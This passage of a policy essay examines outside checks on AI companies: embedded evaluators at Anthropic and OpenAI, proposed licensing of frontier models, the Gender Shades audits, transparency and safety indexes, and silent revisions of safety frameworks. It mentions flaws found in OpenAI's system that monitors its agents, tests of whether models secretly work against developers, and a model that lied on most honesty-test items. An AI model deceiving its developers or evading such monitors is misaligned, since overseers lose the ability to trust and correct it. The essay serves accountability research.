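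The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, adds that neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions. UK AISI examined the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release in November, which fits the Telegraph's account.

The interruption was apparently short, but it showed that Britain had no legal power to insist on seeing the models, a weakness that more staff or better tests would not fix. The European Commission has that power and would have been in a stronger position.

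### Findings that the public never sees

Suppose CAISI tells a developer about ten weaknesses. The developer fixes six, decides three are unimportant and leaves one alone because fixing it would make the product worse. If the developer later publishes a post about two of the fixes, an outsider cannot tell whether it fixed every weakness CAISI reported.

Only a few of CAISI's evaluations have produced a detailed public account of what the developer changed. Some secrecy is necessary, but testers could safely publish how many serious weaknesses they found, how many the developer said it had fixed, and how many of those fixes held up in a second test. Companies would then have more reason to expect embarrassment if they ignored a finding.

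### Assessors who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are one answer to the limits of short, confidential tests. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The two companies then produced quite different arrangements.

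Anthropic gave six people from METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. METR does not get customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

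Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's statement that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. Readers would then at least know that something was missing and whether METR objected. Anthropic does not give every reviewer these rights, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

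OpenAI kept more control in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards. The evaluators had not checked the patches, so the public must again rely on the company's word.

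OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic, using the terms given in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. At OpenAI, METR is examining reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

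| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, much as a risk employee would | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, some staff | Four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
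| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its actions and monitoring | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and what they miss | Selected models, the tests and results, safety documents, some staff | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
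| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Training runs and the models' internal workings | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

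Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows why access to staff matters. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a safety test short. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rules are better than a veto, but they make the engineer's account difficult to use. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list.

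OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the work because it may well be useful even on these terms, but he notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is the largest gap in holding the company to account, and a longer stay would not close it.

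It is harder to establish who pays for outside testing than who is given access. Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially. OpenAI provides the tools and computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests, but IT Pro's account of the four agreements mentions no fees. Both companies choose their own assessors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the auditing experiment. Even if a company pays its assessors nothing, it may not invite back one that is too critical.

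The remaining dispute is over editorial control. A column in the Financial Express suggests a sensible division of labour. The company could correct errors and point out dangerous details, but the evaluator would control the technical conclusions, and an independent security expert could decide what to withhold. The published version would still record that the parties disagreed. This would let a company keep the method of an attack secret without hiding that the attack worked.

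### The case for tests with the power to block

Embedded evaluators can publish what they find, but they cannot stop a release. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the government should have the power to stop one. He had supported disclosure laws while the risks were uncertain because he thought the laws would produce evidence that would help legislators write better rules later. After Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous a model could be in cyber attacks, he thought disclosure was no longer enough.

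He bases his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a plane before it can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

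Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion page, would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), whose developers have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The Decoder, a news site, adds that evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping around for the most lenient one. This system resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat and would fix the main weakness of the voluntary schemes.

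In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using one internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. These proposals address a gap in testing before release, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

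### Objections from both directions

Few people outside Anthropic welcomed the November proposals (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Some critics think the rules would do too much, and others far too little.

The clearest drawback of government testing is delay. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Testing them one after another for 30 days each would have taken four months. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In his June essay, he also warns about slow regulators, writing that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the approval process and that a surge of drugs designed with AI would overwhelm it.

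An AI regulator might be no faster. Amodei replies that he worries more about delay when regulating the uses of AI, such as new medicines, and more about danger when regulating AI itself. This explains why he would accept some delay, but not how a queue would be avoided. The option of licensing private testers is a better reply, since a government can license more of them when demand rises. Making every American company wait equally long would also stop cautious ones from falling behind careless American rivals, although it would not restrain Chinese developers.

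Others suspect that the rules would protect the companies proposing them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, considers Clark and Amodei sincere. But sincere people can still write rules that suit their own company. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued more specifically that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

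The size thresholds largely resolve the complaint about cost, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can pay for an audit. They do less to limit the influence of established companies, which could still shape the tests around methods they already use. A newcomer with a different design would then have to adapt to those tests. Letting a third party assign evaluators would help with this only if the companies did not also choose the standards.

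Le Pogam also asked who would watch the regulator. The June shutdown of Fable 5 makes this a serious question, since the White House acted suddenly and on disputed evidence. Amodei's proposal limits the blocking power to the four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those limits would improve on what happened in June, when the government already had a way to take a model offline but no published test that the model had failed. Their value would depend on whether a company could challenge a decision soon enough for a successful challenge to make a difference.

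The opposite complaint is that Amodei's rules would let dangerous development continue. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation cannot work because nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. A risky company that passed would then have official approval. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause in advanced development until federal regulations are in place.

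Westover and Sheffield's objection is the hardest to answer, since a model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may still be able to do it. A law could reduce the problem by requiring the company to show that its safeguards are adequate, instead of letting it proceed unless testers prove danger. That would not help with a danger for which no good test exists. Amodei rejects a general pause because he considers it infeasible, does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether companies can build advanced AI safely, which testing has not settled.

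Some critics like the essay but doubt the company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of what they describe. The October draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that another critic, Nathan Calvin, said the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking. Mowshowitz himself did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Amodei answered Calvin by listing decisions in which Anthropic gave something up, including its support for SB 53, California's disclosure law, and its delay of Mythos. To settle the matter, Bullock has proposed that somebody write the strong bill the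 essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

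## Public audits and transparency scores: before and after companies were named

METR and UK AISI need a company's consent to study its unreleased models, but anyone can buy access to a released product, test it and publish results that name the company. Two researchers did this in 2017 with three companies that sold face-analysis software. A follow-up study a year later compared those companies with two that the first study had not named. The products are old and far simpler than today's chatbots, but no other study comes as close to a controlled comparison of how being named affects AI companies.

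### The Gender Shades audit

IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold software that guessed whether a face in a photograph belonged to a man or a woman. Researchers usually tested such software on collections of photographs in which most people had light skin. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two standard collections and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first and 7.4% of the second.

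A collection like that can hide a serious fault. A product that misjudges 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else would still be right about 98% of the time if darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the faces in the test. A buyer who saw only that figure would have no reason to ask more.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection. The researchers tested the three products using the same access as any paying software developer, and calculated error rates separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned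 women and lighter-skinned men. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The highest error rate for that group was 34.7%, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The researchers followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer before they tell the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them. The New York Times reported the findings on 9 February 2018, and two weeks later the researchers presented the paper at a conference, with the companies named. They named several competitors at once so that each would worry that the others would fix the problem first.

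### The same test a year later

Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, covering the three companies from the first audit plus Amazon and Kairos, a face-recognition company.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
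| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Darker-skinned women saw most of the improvement, with error rates falling by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the groups that each product served best and worst shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM responded fastest, releasing a new version 66 days after it received the paper, but that version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of them.

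In 2018, the companies that had not been named performed about as well as the named companies had in 2017. We would expect this if naming works, but the study has a major gap because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon had misclassified 50% of darker-skinned women that year, its error rate would have fallen by almost 19 points without the company being named, slightly more than the smallest improvement among the named companies.

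The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They picked the original three partly for their market share. They added Kairos because it had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because police forces were using its software. Kairos may therefore already have been working on the problem. If so, the comparison understates the audit's effect on the industry, because the audit had already influenced a company it did not name.

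The named companies might also have released better versions anyway, since face analysis was improving quickly. Error rates fell furthest for the group that the audit had drawn attention to, but that group also had the most room to improve, so the pattern doesn't settle the question. Microsoft's own account is more helpful because it shows that the company worked on this particular fault. In a blog post after the audit, Microsoft described changing its training data and testing so that the software would work about equally well on different skin tones.

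The researchers had not shared the test photographs with any company or the public, so the companies could not have trained their software on them, though they could still have trained it on similar portraits they collected themselves. Buolamwini worked on both studies, but this matters less because the result came from counting mistakes rather than from judgement.

The companies changed their products, not only what they disclosed. The audit probably contributed to this, although nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

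### After Amazon was named

*Actionable Auditing* included Amazon as a comparison, but naming the company also made it another test case. According to *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon released an updated product after the results came out, as Microsoft had done. *Saving Face* also tested companies on a new set of faces. Those that had been audited before again had smaller gaps between groups, so their improvement was not limited to the portraits of politicians used in the original audit.

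The improvement may not have gone beyond the original task, gender classification. Face-analysis products do other things too, and Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender, the only task on which researchers had publicly tested both. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only what has been publicly tested.

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, then extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law, and in 2022 it said it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender. The audits had helped make bias in face analysis a public issue, but the companies made their 2020 decisions during national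 protests, so the case for crediting the audits is much weaker here than it is for the new versions of 2018.

Neither audit measured whether fewer people were harmed. More accurate software makes fewer insulting or damaging mistakes, but it may also be more useful for surveillance, so software that scores better on the test could leave some people worse off.

### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The best-known scorecards for today's AI companies mostly grade what a company publishes. In October 2023 a Stanford-led team launched one of them, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products. The team scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with one point for each yes. The indicators include whether the developer discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run, whether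 it discloses how it pays the people who produce training data, and whether it publishes a risk evaluation when it releases a model.

A company earns the last of these points whether the evaluation is reassuring or alarming. All points also count equally, so in the 2025 edition, disclosing how much water the final training run used counts as much as publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the risk evaluation. A developer that acts recklessly could still score 100 if it fully disclosed what it was doing.

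For the first edition, the researchers searched public documents, scored ten companies and let them dispute the results. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. Each of 82 indicators was met by at least one company, so it was possible to disclose far more than most companies did. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, said the team hoped the comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve.

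Companies disclosed more over the next six months. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), published in May, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and fourteen did. The average score rose to 58 and the best to 85. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies in the 2024 edition published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company that had also been in the first edition published something new, and some set up internal procedures for compiling their answers.

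This is good evidence that the Index increased disclosure, because the information had not been public before and the companies released it in reports written for the Index. It is weaker evidence that the original ranking shamed them into it, because the researchers had also changed the method, and a company that receives a form with 100 questions may fill it in just because it was asked. Some of the disclosures were also easy to make. Much of the new information about the people who produce training data came from companies explaining that they did not use any. Other companies made more substantial disclosures, revealing for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

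### Why the average fell in 2025

In December 2025 the average was 40.69, which Wan and colleagues give as 40 and the project's website rounds to 41. Some companies had withdrawn most of what they had disclosed the year before, but the lower average does not show that companies in general had done so, because it does not measure the same thing as the two earlier averages.

| Edition | Average | Companies scored | Indicators | Who compiled the information |
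|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Original 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 40 | 13 | Revised 100 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers rewrote the indicators to keep up with the industry and made several of them harder to satisfy. Earlier editions had two indicators for defining and describing a model's capabilities. The new edition replaces them with a question about which capabilities the developer specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. A company that published the same general description in both years could have lost both points.

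The companies in the Index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney joined, and the last two scored only 14 each. Without those two, the average would have been about 46, so they account for nearly five points of its 17-point fall.

Comparing only the companies in both editions removes the effect of the change in companies, but not the effect of the change in questions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, which the harder indicators could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral fell from 55 to 18. The new questions alone are a poor explanation for drops as large as Meta's and Mistral's, since Amazon answered the same questions.

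Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Mistral submitted its own report in 2024, but that the researchers had to compile one for it from public sources in 2025. Wan and colleagues observe that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so this change is a further reason for Mistral's lower score. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers also compiled Anthropic's report and Anthropic lost only five points. Meta submitted its own report, yet among the six companies that have been in every edition, it went from the highest score in 2023 to the lowest in 2025.

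AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, is the clearest case of a retreat. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. The public therefore had less information than before, regardless of any change in the questions.

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Wan and colleagues note that the top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, which would fit the idea that disclosure works when buyers use it in decisions they already make. But Amazon also counts as business-focused and finished in the middle, and four companies are too few to establish a pattern.

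The researchers generally think that scores depend more on how much each company cares about transparency than on pressure across the industry. They note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. If that is right, a public ranking can make large companies meet a modest standard but has little effect beyond that. This is a reasonable guess, but the Index cannot test it, and Meta's score of 31 suggests that the standard is low.

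Stanford's page for the Index still lists the December 2025 edition as current, so the scores do not yet cover the period since California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. If the average rises in the next edition, the cause could be the law rather than the ranking.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, tries to grade companies on safety itself. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. At the start of December, it was still the only edition listed among the recent projects on the institute's home page.

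The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and send each company a 35-question survey. They pass the evidence to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each expert grades the areas they know about from A to F, against fixed standards rather than against other companies. The experts use no formula to weight the indicators. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades to get an overall grade.

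| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

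"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Every company earned a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety. The experts may have set a higher standard for existential safety, since nobody has a proven method for controlling such systems. Still, the difference shows why an overall grade is hard to interpret, since a company can raise its grade by publishing more without being any better prepared.

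It is hard to find a company that changed its conduct because of these grades. Meta is the best candidate. It failed in the first edition in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By summer 2026 it had a D+, and the experts had credited it with a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the US approached. In its summary of each company's progress, the Institute doesn't attribute any improvements to earlier grades.

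Bad publicity also had no consistent effect. The Fortune article *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for some of the worst grades in the winter edition. Meta's grade then rose slightly, while DeepSeek and xAI fell from a D to an F, and xAI for the first time did not return the institute's survey. At the top of the table, two years of grades had not stopped Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their promises to pause development. The experts criticised this change, and Axios reported it under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

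Even small changes in the grades are hard to interpret. Between the two latest editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. Meta's rise from a D to a D+ could be due to better conduct, better documents, or these small changes in the panel and the evidence it reviewed.

### Objections to the grades

Mistral came last. It told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so it cannot watch for misuse on other people's computers or withdraw a model after release. It may therefore lose points for things it cannot do, under a method designed for companies that keep control of their models. But Mistral could still answer the survey and publish a safety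 framework, which is one of the institute's main recommendations to the company. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones, because it relies mostly on public information. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

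Some of the indicators measure agreement with a particular view of AI more than safety. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company might test its models carefully and still think such a ban unworkable. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey, so refusing to cooperate counts against it directly and also leaves gaps in the evidence for other indicators.

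The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential and publishes only the averages. This protects the experts from pressure, but readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone thought the company was mediocre or that half the panel gave it an A and the other half an F. Publishing the range of grades, without names, would solve most of this problem.

### Who agrees to be scored

Both indexes depend on companies that choose to take part. For the 2025 transparency index, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, seven of which wrote their own reports. Five of the nine companies in the safety index answered the survey. Companies that cooperate are likely to have something good to report, or staff who already wanted to publish more. The rise in 2024 therefore shows what willing companies did when asked. It is much weaker evidence about a company like xAI, which did not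 write its own report for the transparency index and later stopped answering the safety survey.

The Gender Shades researchers avoided this difficulty. They bought access to the products, counted the mistakes and repeated the test a year later with the same photographs, so no company could improve its result by writing a better document. Much of what people want to know about frontier models is harder to test from outside, such as whether a company would stop a dangerous training run. But outsiders can already test some things this way, including how often a commercial chatbot gives dangerous help in response to questions its developer has never seen.

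Such a test could also avoid the main weakness of the face-analysis studies. Auditors would test every company on the same day, tell them all that an audit was under way, and randomly choose half to receive their results and answer for them publicly first. Six months later, the auditors would test every company again before naming the rest. The comparison would be rough because there are so few frontier developers, and it would be wrong to withhold findings of a serious danger for six months. For ordinary faults, though, the test would give researchers the figures that nobody collected for Amazon and Kairos in 2017.

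## Published promises compared with later conduct

Mistral could complain that the AI Safety Index judged it by the wrong standard, but a company has weaker grounds for that complaint when outsiders hold it to its own promises. AI companies have published many promises since 2023, and several researchers have compared them with the companies' later conduct or with the promises that replaced them.

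### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they kept these promises.

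Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

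The companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it scores Palantir inconsistently. Encouraging outsiders to report flaws, mainly by offering rewards, had the next lowest average, at 34%.

A company with excellent security may score zero on that commitment because it doesn't want to reveal the details to thieves. But a reward scheme only works if people know about it, so a zero there probably means that the company had no such scheme for its AI models.

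High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of them got the points without making any models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues doubt whether a promise as vague as "protect children" means much.

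The study's main limit is that its scores are mostly evidence about disclosure. The researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could keep a promise privately and score zero, or exaggerate and score a point. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, for example, but they would want to do that anyway to sell the models.

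### Rules specific enough to break

The companies' safety frameworks are more specific, so outsiders have a better chance of catching a breach. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs apparent breaches and changes to companies' safety policies on a website called Watchtower. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the nonprofit also noticed Anthropic had deleted several of the White House commitments from its transparency website, apparently without telling anyone.

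Gallagher describes some of the project's cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI published an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

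In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as high-capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards for such models against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

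Google's framework calls for new evaluations when a model's performance increases materially. Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had carried out additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

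These three cases show that outsiders can find discrepancies when companies publish specific rules and test results, although two of the cases depend on disputed readings of a rule. A log of apparent breaches cannot be used to measure how often companies break their promises, because nobody records the promises they keep. A company also may not act on a discrepancy once it is found, and Gallagher does not report that any of the three companies withdrew its model.

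### Changes that companies leave out

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Suppose a framework says in January that outsiders will test every new model, and in June the company changes "will" to "may". Someone who first reads the framework in July cannot tell that the company once promised more.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies tell readers about changes like this. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what a test result would lead to.

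For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn what had changed and in which direction. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number that the company mentioned only vaguely and *S* the number it did not mention at all, the **silent revision rate** is:

- Strict: (*S* + *P*) / *M*
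- Lenient: *S* / *M*

Suppose the imaginary company Aster makes five material changes to its framework and describes them in a blog post:

| Old promise | New promise | What Aster writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Test every six months | "We will test every six months instead of every three" | Announced |
| Give outside testers four weeks | Give them two weeks | "We have updated our arrangements for outside testers" | Partly announced |
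| Publish all test results | None | Nothing | Silent |
| The board approves risky releases | The chief executive approves them | Nothing | Silent |
| None | Report any theft of a model within a day | "We will now report thefts within a day" | Announced |

Aster's strict rate is 3/5, or 60%, and its lenient rate is 2/5, or 40%.

The real companies did about as badly. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies failed to identify 252 of them clearly (a strict rate of 64%), including 118 that they did not mention at all (a lenient rate of 30%).

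| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

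xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. The last, in June 2026, replaced the 50% limit on MASK with a general statement about judging whether risks are acceptable.

A vague description of a change can mislead readers more than no mention of it. Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from recent rates. In September 2025 it removed the "2x", which made the threshold harder to apply, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Microsoft switched from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve and called this "adjusting the update cadence".

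Longer explanations did not reliably identify changes more clearly. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words but did not clearly identify two-thirds of the changes. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline (a marked-up copy) would show every edit, but readers would still have to work out which ones matter. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the February 2026 one, which was its largest.

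### Which way the promises moved

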